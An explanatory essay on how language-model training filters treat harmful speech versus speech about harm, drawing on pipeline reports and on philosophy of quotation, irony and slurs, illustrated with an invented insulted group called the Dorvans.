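# Should Training Filters Distinguish Harmful Speech from Speech About Harm?

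## How filters decide what a language model reads

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from examples, most of them from the public web. Developers select this text using training filters, which are automatic rules or classifiers that exclude text from a model's training data. They keep a fraction of the pages and discard the rest, including much that they judge harmful.

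These filters remove some harmful speech, which itself does wrong by demeaning, threatening or inciting. They also remove some speech about harm, which reports, quotes, analyses, recalls or opposes harmful speech or acts. The two often share their most conspicuous words, because a newspaper can hardly report what a speaker shouted at a rally without printing some of it. Whether training filters should distinguish between them depends partly on a philosophical account of the difference and partly on experiments with filters and models.

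Training has two main phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers train the base model to behave as an assistant. Developers filter text in both phases, but pretraining uses far more of it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, used 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to pretrain its Olmo 3 models.

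### From web page to training text

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 of its snapshots and extracted the readable text from each page's code. It then removed pages with blocked addresses, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repeated passages, and pages in languages other than English. That left 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. It used one classifier to sort these by topic and another to score their quality, then dropped the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic. The final mixture contains 3.15 billion web pages, about one in eighty of the original documents.

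Most of these removals have nothing to do with harm, but harm filters run in the same pipeline, and the order depends largely on how much computing each step takes. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, the address check took under 2% of the processing time, while scoring pages for quality took about a quarter. Most developers therefore check addresses first and run learned classifiers late. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes this pattern in two widely used open collections: FineWeb begins with an address filter, and DCLM ends with a learned quality classifier.

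Computing time differs greatly even between classifiers. *Common Corpus* (2025) introduces a small toxicity classifier that handles 100,000 text samples in 5 minutes, while a general language model of modest size needs 3.4 hours. If a web page took as long as one of those samples, the 9.7 billion pages above would take the small classifier about eleven months and the language model almost 38 years on the same hardware. Developers can spread the work over many machines, but they still have to pay for them.

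When the steps that need the least compute run first, a page they remove never reaches the later steps, however well it would have done there. *Anti-AI in the Wild* describes Iocaine, a program that feeds nonsense to AI companies' web crawlers. DCLM's early rules remove all of Iocaine's output, while the quality classifier at the end would have kept 89.7% of it. The crude rules did better than the classifier here, but they could easily do worse with news reports or memoirs, where a word list may remove a page that a discerning classifier would have kept.

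### The main kinds of filter

The simplest filter for harm is a word blocklist. The best-known case is C4, a collection that Google researchers built from a single Common Crawl snapshot. They dropped every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, released versions of C4 with and without this step. The blocklist removed 8% of the pages (from 395 to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 to 156 billion), so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept. This is probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, which puts essays and histories at greater risk than one-line insults.

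Blocklists can also work on single sentences. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested two lists by flagging each sentence that contained a listed term. Ambiguous words are a nuisance at either level. *Fietje* (2024), which describes a Dutch model, acknowledges that its blocklist includes words with inoffensive meanings, such as "zak", which is an insult but also the ordinary word for a bag.

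A list of blocked addresses removes entire sites. The list behind *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) has 4.6 million domains. Newer projects such as *From Data to Device* (2026) use a public list called UT1, whose categories include adult content, malware and fake news. Before analyzing any content, the *FLUX* (2026) pipeline removes all pages from sites in any UT1 category. Further rules then search the remaining addresses for banned strings of letters. The RefinedWeb team found that common blocklists wrongly include popular blogging platforms, and one such entry removes every blog on the platform.

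Toxicity classifiers examine the text itself. A developer trains a small model on examples that people have labelled, then uses it to score new texts. The classifier in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) learned from 320,000 examples and outputs a probability between 0 and 1 that a text contains obscenity, threats, insults or identity-based hate. The developer must also choose the score above which texts are removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier used 0.8 for two of their classifiers, following earlier research. The *Apertus* (2025) team, which built an open multilingual model in Switzerland, instead removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each of nine languages. This removes the same share from every language, however much abuse each contains. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi collection that keeps its 498,892 highest-scoring documents in a separate set for research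 on toxicity instead of deleting them.

The labelled examples used to train a classifier matter as much as the threshold. *Dolma* (2024), the Allen Institute's earlier collection, used forum comments. A classifier trained on comments then scores court reports and memoirs, which are much longer and contain far more quotation.

Quality classifiers score how closely a page resembles text that the developer considers good. For *Olmo 3*, the good examples came from collections of chatbot conversations and answered questions, and the bad ones came from ordinary web text. These scores are a poor guide to harm. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, one classifier, trained on pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed 45% of all sentences but left 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged. A quality classifier may also give a page a low score only because of its subject. Reflection AI checked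 the classifier it trained for its Beam model against a small set of deliberately difficult cases, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives well-written documents on taboo subjects as the example.

Finally, developers can have a language model grade the pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes adapting models from Alibaba's Qwen series to score every document on measures including factual accuracy, coherence and safety. Of all these methods, this one is the most likely to take context into account, but it is also the most expensive, so many developers reserve it for doubtful cases.

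Two filters that run a quick check before a more careful one differ in how they can treat speech about harm. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a filter for removing knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Its first step can accept a document or send it for review, but can't reject it. A list of about 6,000 terms is used to accept about 90% of documents, and a classifier reviews those that contain two or more of the terms. The whole procedure adds less than 1% to the computation used in training. In *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for post-training data, the first step can also reject texts. With the settings in its example, a toxicity classifier accepts texts that score below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5, and a language model reviews only the texts in between. The documentation advises raising the threshold for acceptance for clinical,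 legal and social-science text, because such text discusses sensitive topics without being toxic. This avoids some unnecessary reviews, but the toolkit still rejects a witness statement that scores 0.6 without sending it to the language model.

### One insult in six forms

Suppose a people called the Dorvans have some neighbours who like to say "Dorvans are vermin". The sentence can appear on the web in at least six forms.

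| Form | Text on the page |
|---|---|
| Assertion | Dorvans are vermin. |
| Approving quotation | My grandfather always said "Dorvans are vermin", and he was right. |
| News report | The candidate told Tuesday's rally that "Dorvans are vermin". Police made four arrests. |
| Rebuttal | "Dorvans are vermin" is an old lie. Nobody who has lived beside them believes it. |
| Victim's testimony | They painted "Dorvans are vermin" on our door the week my son was born. |
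| Dictionary or history entry | *Vermin*, 2: a term of abuse for people, as in the wartime slogan "Dorvans are vermin". |

The assertion and the approving quotation are harmful speech, because quoting the insult to agree with it also insults the Dorvans. The other four are speech about harm.

A page-level blocklist removes all six if it contains "vermin" and keeps all six if it doesn't. Adding or dropping other words makes no difference, because the insult is the same string of letters each time. But a reworded insult such as "Dorvans breed like rats" passes a list that still blocks the dictionary.

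Removing individual sentences gives odder results. The news report shrinks to "Police made four arrests." The rebuttal loses its first sentence, so "it" in the second no longer refers to anything. A blocklist of web addresses sorts the six texts by publisher. It keeps the newspaper and the dictionary but removes a forum known for abuse, along with any rebuttals its members posted there.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

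Three measures describe how well a filter works, and they can give very different impressions of the same result. Take 10,000 pages and an imaginary filter with these counts:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Speech about harm | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| All other pages | 48 | 9,652 | 9,700 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful pages that the filter removes (80 of 100, or 80%). Precision is the share of removed pages that are harmful (80 of 278, or 29%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless pages that the filter marks as harmful (198 of 9,900, or 2%).

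Seven in ten of the pages this filter removed were harmless, although its recall and false positive rate might satisfy a developer who saw nothing else. Harmful pages are rare, so even a low false positive rate removes many harmless ones. That rate is also an average over all harmless pages, and the filter removes 75% of speech about harm but 0.5% of other harmless pages. The average is therefore almost no help in judging how the filter treats news reports or testimony. Measuring that requires a test set that labels them separately.

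Published figures are seldom so complete. *Olmo 3* reports that the topic classifier has a precision of 0.894 and a recall of 0.575 on adult content. This means that about nine in ten of the pages it labels as adult are adult, and that it misses more than four in ten adult pages. Reflection AI reports precision, recall and false positive rate together, but for a filter that catches faulty transcriptions of scanned pages.

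### What developers disclose

Outsiders mostly have to guess how filters aimed at harm work. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and data collections and found that openness had declined. Some earlier developers published their filters, and C4's developers also published the unfiltered data. Later reports tend to include a sentence or two about filtering. Google mentions safety filtering "based on our policies" in its Gemini report, and Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of harm filtering in the reports on GPT-4, Claude or DeepSeek-V3. EleutherAI observed in 2025 that some companies report filtering pretraining data for safety, but that none describes its methods or how much data it removes.

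Reflection AI's November 2026 report on Beam devotes pages of formulas and charts to quality filtering, but only one paragraph to safety filtering of the pretraining data. That paragraph mentions the removal of duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content, and adds that future filtering will target individual harms. It names no classifier, threshold or quantity.

*Olmo 3* is far more open and even reports the cost of its first round of filtering, about $11,300. Its web filtering steps include a blocklist for spam and adult sites but no toxicity classifier, although the same institute had used one for Dolma. Under those steps alone, all six sentences about the Dorvans could enter the training data if they appeared on pages of decent quality.

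### Why some choice is unavoidable

Few developers seem to have set out to remove testimony or news reports. The C4 word list came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which used it to keep certain words out of its search suggestions. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) quotes the company's guiding principle: "What wouldn't we want to *suggest* that people look at?" That test is sensible for search suggestions, but applying it to training data determines what a model may learn from, which Shutterstock was not considering.

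Filtering rules can exclude whole kinds of writing by accident. Reflection AI found that a standard set of quality rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the text in each field when applied to the mathematical, scientific and programming pages it had chosen to keep. The company noticed because it wanted that material. No comparable group of engineers is looking out for victims' testimony, so a similar loss there could go unnoticed.

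Filtering less also doesn't avoid the problem. *RefinedWeb* followed a principle of "neutral filtering." To avoid adding biases, it used no learned classifiers except to identify languages, and it filtered adult content by web address alone. But someone still had to compile the list of blocked domains and decide how much weight to give the words in the addresses. On any site that isn't blocked, this approach keeps both the insult and the report of it. A developer who uses no filter makes the same decision for the entire web. Each of the six sentences is either included in the training data or left out, and the open question is whether that decision should depend at all on the difference between insulting the Dorvans and writing about the insult.

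## Using words, mentioning them and quoting them

Only the first of the six sentences about the Dorvans calls them vermin directly. In the other five, the writer puts the insult in quotation marks and presents it as something that people say, paint or write. Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. A training filter that relied on this difference would sort the six sentences wrongly, because it would group the grandson who quotes the insult in order to agree with it with the family who found it on their door.

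### Use and mention

A speaker uses a word to talk about what it stands for, and mentions it to talk about the word itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the examples "Jim went to Paris", which is about a man, and "'Jim' has three letters", which is about his name.

In *Mathematical Logic* (1940), the logician W. V. Quine recommended the careful use of quotation marks as the main safeguard against confusing objects with their names. He also described a whole quotation as a single word, whose parts "count for no more than serifs or syllables". On this view, Cicero's name matters no more to the sentence "'Cicero' has six letters" than the verb "let" does inside "letters". A newspaper that quotes the candidate would then not really be writing the word "vermin" at all, and a blocklist that removes the page would be making the same mistake as one that matches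 "cat" in "cattle".

Davidson (1979) argued in *Quotation* that ordinary quotation can't work like this. People can form and understand endlessly many quotations, including quotations of symbols they have never seen, so they can't be learning them one by one as they learn names. Quine's view also removes the link between a phrase and its quotation. Expressions that begin and end with quotation marks would have no more in common than names that begin and end with "a", such as Alabama and Atlanta. A few philosophers have since defended versions of the older view, pointing out that some names also follow a rule. For example, a visitor can understand "East 6th Street" without having seen it.

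Davidson proposed that quotation marks work like a pointing gesture, directing the reader to the words inside them. On this view, "'Alice swooned' is a sentence" amounts to "Alice swooned. The expression of which this is an instance is a sentence." The displayed words need not contribute their meaning to the sentence around them.

But a writer can mention words and use them at the same time. Davidson's example is "Quine says that quotation 'has a certain anomalous feature'", which reports both what Quine thought and that he used those words. If the quoted words were only mentioned, the sentence would lack a verb phrase and would not be grammatical. The news report about the Dorvans likewise tells readers what the candidate claimed and which words he chose. A labelling scheme that allows only "use" or "mention" has no correct label for it.

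In a 1998 paper, Paul Saka distinguished mentioning a word from quoting it. He makes mention depend on the speaker's intentions and calls quotation "a formal, grammatical affair" (passage reproduced in Cappelen, Lepore and McKeever 2023, *Notes to Quotation*). On his account, speakers mention a word when they intend to draw attention to something connected with it other than what it normally stands for. Quotation marks can make this intention explicit, but Saka does not think they are compulsory, and he accepts "Cats is a noun" as both grammatical and true. Critics reply that such sentences may contain quotation marks at a deeper level of grammar, even though the writer has left them out. This dispute hardly matters to a filter, because on either view the marks may be missing from the page.

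### Kinds of quotation

Cappelen and Lepore (1997), in *Varieties of Quotation*, distinguish at least four kinds of quotation: pure, direct, indirect and mixed. Scare quotes are a fifth, although philosophers disagree about whether they differ from mixed quotation.

| Kind | Example | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | "Vermin" has six letters. | Talks about the word without attributing it to anybody |
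| Direct | The candidate said, "Dorvans are vermin." | Gives the speaker's words |
| Indirect | The candidate said that Dorvans are vermin. | Gives the content, perhaps in other words |
| Mixed | The candidate said that Dorvans "are vermin". | Gives the content and some of the words |
| Scare quotes | These "vermin" run the town's only hospital. | Uses the word but keeps a distance from it |

Cappelen and Lepore observe that an indirect report can be true even if the speaker used none of its words. A reader who sees "vermin" in one therefore can't be sure whether the candidate or the reporter chose the word. Direct and mixed quotation follow the speaker's words more closely, but still not exactly, because reporters remove hesitations, correct grammar and translate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the report that Kant said concepts without intuition "are empty", although his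 words were "sind leer".

Quotation marks can also change whom a pronoun refers to. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a newspaper writes that Alan Greenspan's accord with the labour secretary had proved "quite a surprise to both of us". "Us" means Greenspan and the secretary, not the journalists. Suppose a newspaper reports that a candidate promised to clear the Dorvans out of "our streets". A program that strips punctuation before scoring the text would attribute the "our", and the hostility with it, to the newspaper.

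Scare quotes are harder to classify. Davidson once decided to put single marks around words he was mentioning and double marks around words he was using but wanted to flag as odd. After a couple of years he realised that the second group mixed use with mention, and he gave up. Some quotation marks neither mention a word nor flag it as odd. The encyclopedia cites a packet from a shoebox that reads "Do not 'eat'!", where the marks only add emphasis. A landlord's sign reading *No "Dorvans"* would be just as hostile without the marks.

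### Repeating a thought to show an attitude

A speaker can also repeat other people's words without quotation marks. In *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, Sperber and Wilson (1981) explained irony as "echoic mention", which they later called echoic use. As Garmendia (2018) summarises the account in *Irony as Echo*, an ironic speaker echoes a thought or remark that she attributes to somebody else and dissociates herself from it. In an example from *Irony and relevance* (Sperber and Wilson, 1998), one person promises to be ready at five at the latest, and another answers, "Sure, you'll be ready at five."

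The same can happen to the insult. Someone might write: "Oh yes, Dorvans are vermin. One of them spent Tuesday night pulling your children out of the river." Apart from the "Oh yes", the first sentence matches the plain assertion word for word, but the writer means to ridicule the claim.

Readers can recognise an echo only if they can work out what it echoes. Sperber and Wilson imagine that a tennis player, John, reaches a semi-final and Mary remarks that he "was certainly knocked out early". This is ironic if she is talking to people who expected or wanted him to lose. If nobody did, the irony fails. Speakers can always echo general hopes and standards, which is why "lovely weather" works in any downpour, but readers can recognise an echo of a particular prejudice only if they know that somebody holds it. On a forum, the post being mocked may be directly above the reply that mocks it, but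 a filter that scores the reply separately lacks that context.

Attitudes to an echoed thought also vary by degree. Shakespeare's Mark Antony sounds more ironic each time he repeats that Brutus is an honourable man, and no single repetition marks the change from respect to contempt. Some speakers approve of the thought they echo. In one of Sperber and Wilson's cases, a boy whose parents neglect the house while they campaign for the planet says, "Our home is an environment." He agrees with the thought but complains that his parents don't act on it. The Dorvans' neighbour who repeats his grandfather's saying also approves of what he echoes, so detecting an echo isn't enough to tell whether the writer is spreading the insult or fighting it.

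### A definition that annotators can apply

Training a classifier requires people to label thousands of sentences, so Shomir Wilson's *The Creation of a Corpus of English Metalanguage* (2012) sets out a working definition of mentioned language. A stretch of text counts as mentioned if the writer produced it to draw attention to one of its own properties, such as its spelling, its meaning or, in a quotation, its original source.

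Even this proved too abstract when Wilson briefly tried to train annotators with it, so Wilson added a substitution test. The annotator replaces the word or phrase in question with "that word", "that name" or "that phrase" and checks whether the sentence still means the same thing. "Spain is the name of a European country" passes, because "that name is the name of a European country" means the same thing. "Spain is a European country" fails, because it becomes "that name is a European country", and a name is not a country.

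The same test applies to the insult. The plain assertion fails, because "that sentence" alone asserts nothing about anyone. The testimony passes, because "They painted that sentence on our door" keeps its meaning, so it mentions the insult. But "My grandfather always said that sentence, and he was right" also passes. The test works as Wilson designed it, and it groups the approving quotation with the testimony.

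Typography turned out to be a poor guide to mention. For *Toward Automatic Processing of English Metalanguage*, Wilson (2013) searched 5,000 Wikipedia articles for phrases in quotation marks, italics or bold that stood close to a word about language, such as "term" or "call". Only 629 of the 2,393 phrases found (26%) were mentioned language. People don't always agree on what counts as mention either. When three more experts labelled 100 of the sentences, all three matched the original label on 76.

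To keep the task manageable, the definition covers only words that appear in the sentence that mentions them. It leaves out remarks about words that appear elsewhere, such as "People don't use those words lightly". Many replies to abuse are remarks of this kind. For example, "What a disgusting thing to say about your neighbours" is speech about harm, but the harmful words are in another post.

### Where mention and speech about harm come apart

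The approving quotation is not the only way to do harm while mentioning. A speaker can hide behind other people: "I'm not saying it myself, but everyone in town says 'Dorvans are vermin'." Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, acknowledge that people can use mention to veil what they really intend. Or imagine a man who prints forty anti-Dorvan sayings, each in quotation marks with its source, and pushes the sheet through a Dorvan family's letterbox. He has mentioned every insult and used none, and the family would be right to feel threatened. (Whether some slurs demean people even when the writer quotes them with disapproval is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

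Quotation marks don't reliably show whether a writer is using words or mentioning them. Online writers often omit the marks, and harmful text sometimes contains them. In one example from Gligorić and colleagues, a hostile post complains about "this 'Islam' nonsense" in schools and says that children are being force-fed it. The reply asks what the writer means by force-fed, but doesn't put the term in quotation marks.

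Another reply begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". Gligorić and colleagues count this as mention because the writer attributes the claim to others. Grammatically, it is closer to an indirect report, which gives the content of a claim without quoting anyone's words. Their broader sense of "mention" suits their purpose of protecting such replies, but it depends on whose claim this is and what the writer thinks of it, not only on whether the writer is talking about words.

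A critic can also paraphrase. "The candidate spoke of the Dorvans as something to be poisoned" condemns the speech without repeating a word of the insult. Replies that repeat their target tend to repeat little of it. Across 1,826 pairs of harmful posts and replies, the longest run of words shared by each pair averaged 3.4 words. Much speech about harm also concerns acts, so there may be no insult to mention, as when a woman writes that the neighbours broke her windows.

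Hatred can be expressed entirely in ordinary words, as in "Would you let a Dorvan near your kitchen?" Gligorić and colleagues note that harmful language is often implicit in this way, and that a question or a hint need not commit the speaker to any belief. A filter can't apply the use-mention distinction here, because the sentence contains no recognisable insult whose use or mention it could check.

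### Form and stance

These cases are easier to understand if we separate the form of the words from the writer's stance towards the insult. The table below has a column for each form and a row for each stance. The six running examples are in italics, and other examples fill the remaining cells.

| Writer's stance | Uses the words | Mentions the words |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing | *Assertion:* Dorvans are vermin. | *Approving quotation:* My grandfather always said "Dorvans are vermin", and he was right. |
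| Neutral | Indirect report: The candidate told the rally that Dorvans are vermin. | *News report:* The candidate told Tuesday's rally that "Dorvans are vermin". *Dictionary or history entry:* a term of abuse for people, as in the wartime slogan "Dorvans are vermin". |
| Opposing | Denial: Dorvans are not vermin. Ironic echo: Oh yes, Dorvans are vermin. One of them pulled your children out of the river. | *Rebuttal:* "Dorvans are vermin" is an old lie. *Victim's testimony:* They painted "Dorvans are vermin" on our door. |

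The news report is a mixed quotation, so it strictly belongs in both columns. This doesn't change the result, because the two harmful texts are in the same row but different columns. A filter that detected mention perfectly would wrongly keep the approving quotation and wrongly remove the denial. Detecting stance perfectly would avoid both mistakes.

Stance is harder to detect than quotation marks, however. The rebuttal and the approving quotation differ only in what surrounds the insult, and the words that show the writer's stance ("an old lie", "he was right") are not on any list of abusive terms. The testimony contains no word of disapproval. Readers infer the writer's attitude from the fact that it was her door and her son had just been born, and that inference takes some knowledge of how people feel about their homes and children.

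A filter would also have to work out whose stance it has found. If a reporter interviews the grandson and prints his whole remark, including "and he was right", the page contains an endorsement by the grandson, not by the newspaper. A statement that rejects one insult can also contain another, as in "Dorvans aren't vermin. It's the people across the river who are". A filter that stopped at the denial would keep a harmful page.

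To track harm, a filter would therefore have to recognise a demeaning or threatening message with or without a listed word, attribute it to the right person, and judge the writer's attitude to it from the whole page. Developers rarely ask annotators for labels that would teach a classifier to do this. A typical question, according to Gligorić and colleagues, is whether a text contains "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful, or unreasonable language". A careful annotator could answer yes for all six sentences about the Dorvans. If developers asked instead whether the writer endorses the insult, the answers would separate the assertion and the approving quotation from the other four.

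## Why a quoted slur can still wound

"Vermin" is an ordinary word for rats and lice that a speaker can use against any group of people, whereas a slur insults one particular group for something like race, religion or sexual orientation. Suppose the Dorvans' neighbours also have a slur for them, "grusk" (an invented word). The mother's testimony might read: "They painted 'Grusks out' on our door the week my son was born." Few readers would accuse her of insulting Dorvans, but a Dorvan reader might still wince at the word.

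Philosophers disagree about why a quoted slur can still wound. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, hold that a slur keeps its "pejorative sting" even when it is quoted or displayed. They note that scholarly papers on slurs often open with a warning and an apology, and that media companies often censor the words even when they are only mentioned. A filter has some reason to remove the mother's page if this sting makes the page itself harmful, but otherwise it would delete a victim's account for no benefit.

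### Derogation and offence

Derogation is the act of demeaning a group or person, while offence is what a hearer feels. *The Instability of Slurs* (Davis and McCready, 2020) traces offence to how the history and attitudes that a slur calls up affect listeners, and derogation to what listeners infer about the speaker's attitudes and intentions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* distinguishes the noun "slur", which names a kind of word, from the verb, which names an action. A page can therefore contain a slur without its writer slurring anyone.

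Derogation and offence can each occur alone. When four neighbours talk about grusks over a card game, with no Dorvan in the house, nobody takes offence, but they demean the Dorvans and harden one another's contempt. Someone may also upset a listener without demeaning anybody, by saying an unrelated word that sounds like a slur. *Slurs and Negation* (Carrus and Panzeri, 2016) quotes the philosopher Christopher Hom's observation that the taboo on slurs extends even to such words.

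Bolinger's *The Pragmatics of Slurs* divides offence further. Offence is actual if a hearer feels it, warranted if the speaker has done something that morally justifies it, and rational if the hearer has good evidence that it is warranted. Suppose a newcomer has picked up "grusk" from a neighbour and uses it, thinking it is the polite term. On Bolinger's account, a Dorvan who takes offence is responding rationally, but the offence is not warranted, because the newcomer does not know what the word conveys.

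Even the category "slur" depends on social judgement. In *The Social Life of Slurs*, Nunberg (2016) counted 17 appearances of "racial slur" before 1960 in a large archive of newspapers and magazines, and 2,015 in the 1980s. Most of the early ones referred to insulting remarks rather than particular words. Nunberg adds that people rarely call a word a slur if they think its targets deserve it. Sailing enthusiasts call the owners of motor boats "stinkpotters", for example, and hardly anyone considers that a slur. Whoever compiles a blocklist therefore makes a moral judgement about which groups need protection, as well as a linguistic one about which words are rude.

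### Contempt as part of the meaning

Four sentences are enough to distinguish the main accounts of slurs: "Ana is a grusk", "Ana is not a grusk", "The candidate said that Ana is a grusk", and the same report with the description of Ana in quotation marks.

Hom (2008), and later Hom and Robert May (2013), put the contempt in the word's literal meaning. On this view, "Ana is a grusk" means roughly that Ana is Dorvan and despicable because of it. Negation and reports then affect the contempt as they affect the rest of the meaning. "Ana is not a grusk" denies the whole description, an indirect report attributes it to the candidate, and a quotation only displays it, so of the four sentences only the plain assertion derogates.

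The negated sentence is awkward for this view. "Dorvans are not vermin" rejects an insult, but "Ana is not a grusk" sounds like a remark about Ana's ancestry from someone comfortable using the word. Hom replies that listeners feel squeamish about the word, which is different from witnessing derogation. He adds that choosing a slur suggests that the speaker shares the prejudice behind it. This reply is consistent, but it places much of what listeners react to outside the word's literal meaning, so something else has to explain it.

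A second group of theories separates the description from the contempt. On these theories, "Ana is a grusk" asserts only that Ana is Dorvan, but it also conveys contempt for Dorvans. Timothy Williamson (2009) treats the contempt as a conventional implicature, something a word implies by convention without affecting whether the sentence is true. "She is rich but kind" is true in the same circumstances as "She is rich and kind", but the word "but" implies a contrast. *It's not what you said, it's the way you said it* (2013) also defends this approach. Christopher Potts (2007) treats the contempt as expressive, like swearing. One of his examples, which Bolinger cites, is "Herman believes that Hella's damn dog is dead". The belief is Herman's, but "damn" expresses the speaker's opinion of the dog. By the same reasoning, a reporter who writes that the candidate said Ana is a grusk expresses his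 own contempt for Dorvans. Negating the sentence doesn't remove the contempt, but quoting the candidate directly does, because the words inside the quotation marks are the candidate's.

This seems too harsh on some people who report slurs. Philippe Schlenker imagines a speaker who says that he isn't prejudiced against white people but that John is, and then uses a slur to report that John considers the listener the worst of them. The prejudice appears to be John's alone. Schlenker therefore treats the contempt as a presupposition, an assumption that a sentence depends on. Someone who says "Ana has stopped smoking" assumes that she used to smoke, but in "Tom says that Ana has stopped smoking", that assumption may be only Tom's. Likewise, when someone reports a slur indirectly, the contempt can be the original speaker's alone.

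Elisabeth Camp (2013) argues that a speaker who uses a slur for Ana both classifies her as a Dorvan and commits to a derogating perspective on Dorvans. A perspective is a way of thinking about people, including what one notices about them and how one explains their behaviour, so no single statement captures it. The sentence and the setting determine how prominent each act is and whose perspective the slur expresses. A speaker who negates the sentence is still committed to the perspective. A report usually commits the reporter to it, although the setting can make clear that only the candidate holds it. Quoting the slur normally displays the perspective without endorsing it.

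Bolinger thinks a simpler theory doesn't need to define a "slurring perspective". One neighbour may think Dorvans lazy and another may think them cunning and tireless, so it is hard to say which perspective "grusk" expresses. A defender of Camp can answer that this vagueness is realistic, because the two neighbours still understand each other when they use the word.

On all these accounts, a slur conveys something demeaning, and Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore raise the same objection to each. If quotation marks stop a slur from conveying its content, a quoted slur should be harmless, yet it can offend. Defenders reply that a word can bring its content to a reader's mind even when the writer only mentions it. "'Auschwitz' has nine letters" is about spelling, but most readers will think of the camp. On this view, a reader's distress at the mother's testimony is real and comes from what the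 word means, but the mother has not demeaned anyone.

Defenders accept that a person can insult someone while quoting a slur. A man might corner a Dorvan colleague and lecture him, smirking, on the origins of the word "grusk". But he could do the same while saying "the G-word", which suggests that the insult comes from his behavior, not the quoted word.

### A forbidden word

Anderson and Lepore argue in *Slurring Words* (2013) that slurs offend because they are prohibited, and that breaking the prohibition offends people who care about it. They hold that the prohibition covers the word wherever it appears, so all four sentences break it. Cepollaro and Zeman (2020) note that on such views a slur always keeps its disparaging force, even in an indirect report. Anderson and Lepore also deny that slurs have any derogatory content, which Tenchini, in *Words in Motion*, describes as a minority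 position.

The theory explains why scholars apologise for examples they don't endorse, but it has more trouble explaining where the prohibition came from. In a thoroughly racist society, a minority might hear a slur every day, find it deeply insulting and lack the power to have it banned. People also forbid words that demean no group, such as ordinary swear words. Bolinger suggests a partial answer for Anderson and Lepore, which is that once a prohibition exists, ignoring it shows flagrant disregard for the wishes of the people it protects. This helps explain the harm now, but not what was wrong with the word before anyone banned it.

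In Lepore's later work, *Inflammatory Language* drops the appeal to taboo and also rejects meaning as the reason slurs offend. It attributes the offence to negative associations that some occurrences of a slur trigger and others don't. In this theory, the word's articulation is what matters. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity*, objects that the theory can't explain how slurs work as tools of derogation. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, argues that an articulation offends only because listeners recognise it as a particular word. If Antony is right, recognition matters more than spelling. Forum readers who see "gru5k" know which word it is, but a blocklist with only the standard spelling will miss it.

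### A revealing choice

Bolinger compares slurs with rudeness. A man who calls his mother "my old lady" in polite company reveals something about himself, because he could easily have said "my mother". Suppose a community has two expressions for the same group, and everyone knows that one is associated with certain attitudes and the other is not. A speaker who knows this and freely chooses the first expression signals that she shares those attitudes.

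A slur can be weak or strong evidence that the speaker despises the group it names. Suppose 1,000 people talk about an imaginary group, the Dorvans, and 100 of them despise Dorvans. If 50 of those 100 use the slur "grusk", and only 5 of the other 900 do, then 50 of the 55 people who use it despise Dorvans. Hearing someone say "grusk" raises the probability that they despise Dorvans from 10% to 91%.

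Negating the sentence doesn't help the speaker, who has still chosen "grusk" over "Dorvan". An indirect report leaves unclear whether the candidate or the reporter chose the word. The reporter could have written that the candidate mentioned that Ana is Dorvan and called her a "grusk". Since this clearer version was available, a reader may reasonably suspect that a reporter who didn't use it is expressing his own view. A direct quotation has to give the candidate's words, so the slur normally isn't evidence of the reporter's opinion of Dorvans.

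The exception is a slur with a familiar stand-in, such as "the N-word", because a writer who prints the slur in full has chosen not to use the stand-in. Bolinger thinks this choice signals something milder than contempt, such as insensitivity or a taste for making people uncomfortable. The signal also depends on the setting, since using the full word is more acceptable in a paper for specialists than in a public speech.

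Bolinger discusses the *Merriam-Webster Dictionary*'s 1998 entry for the best-known slur against black people, which gave "a black person" as the first definition and noted that the word was usually taken to be offensive. Critics, including the civil rights organisation NAACP, felt that the definition itself applied the slur to them. One critic proposed keeping the entry but defining the word as a derogatory term used to dehumanise or oppress. A blocklist would treat both versions alike because both contain the slur, even though the complaint was entirely about how the word was defined.

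Actors also say slurs, and no one thinks they are merely mentioning them. Bolinger thinks audiences accept this when a work needs the slur and has a good enough purpose to justify it. The film *42*, about the baseball player Jackie Robinson, uses the same slur 46 times, including 30 in a scene that re-enacts an opposing manager's heckling. Few people complained about it. Many complained about *Django Unchained*, which uses the slur 110 times but does less to convey how people spoke at the time. A filter that scored the scripts page by page might well give the heckling scene its worst score.

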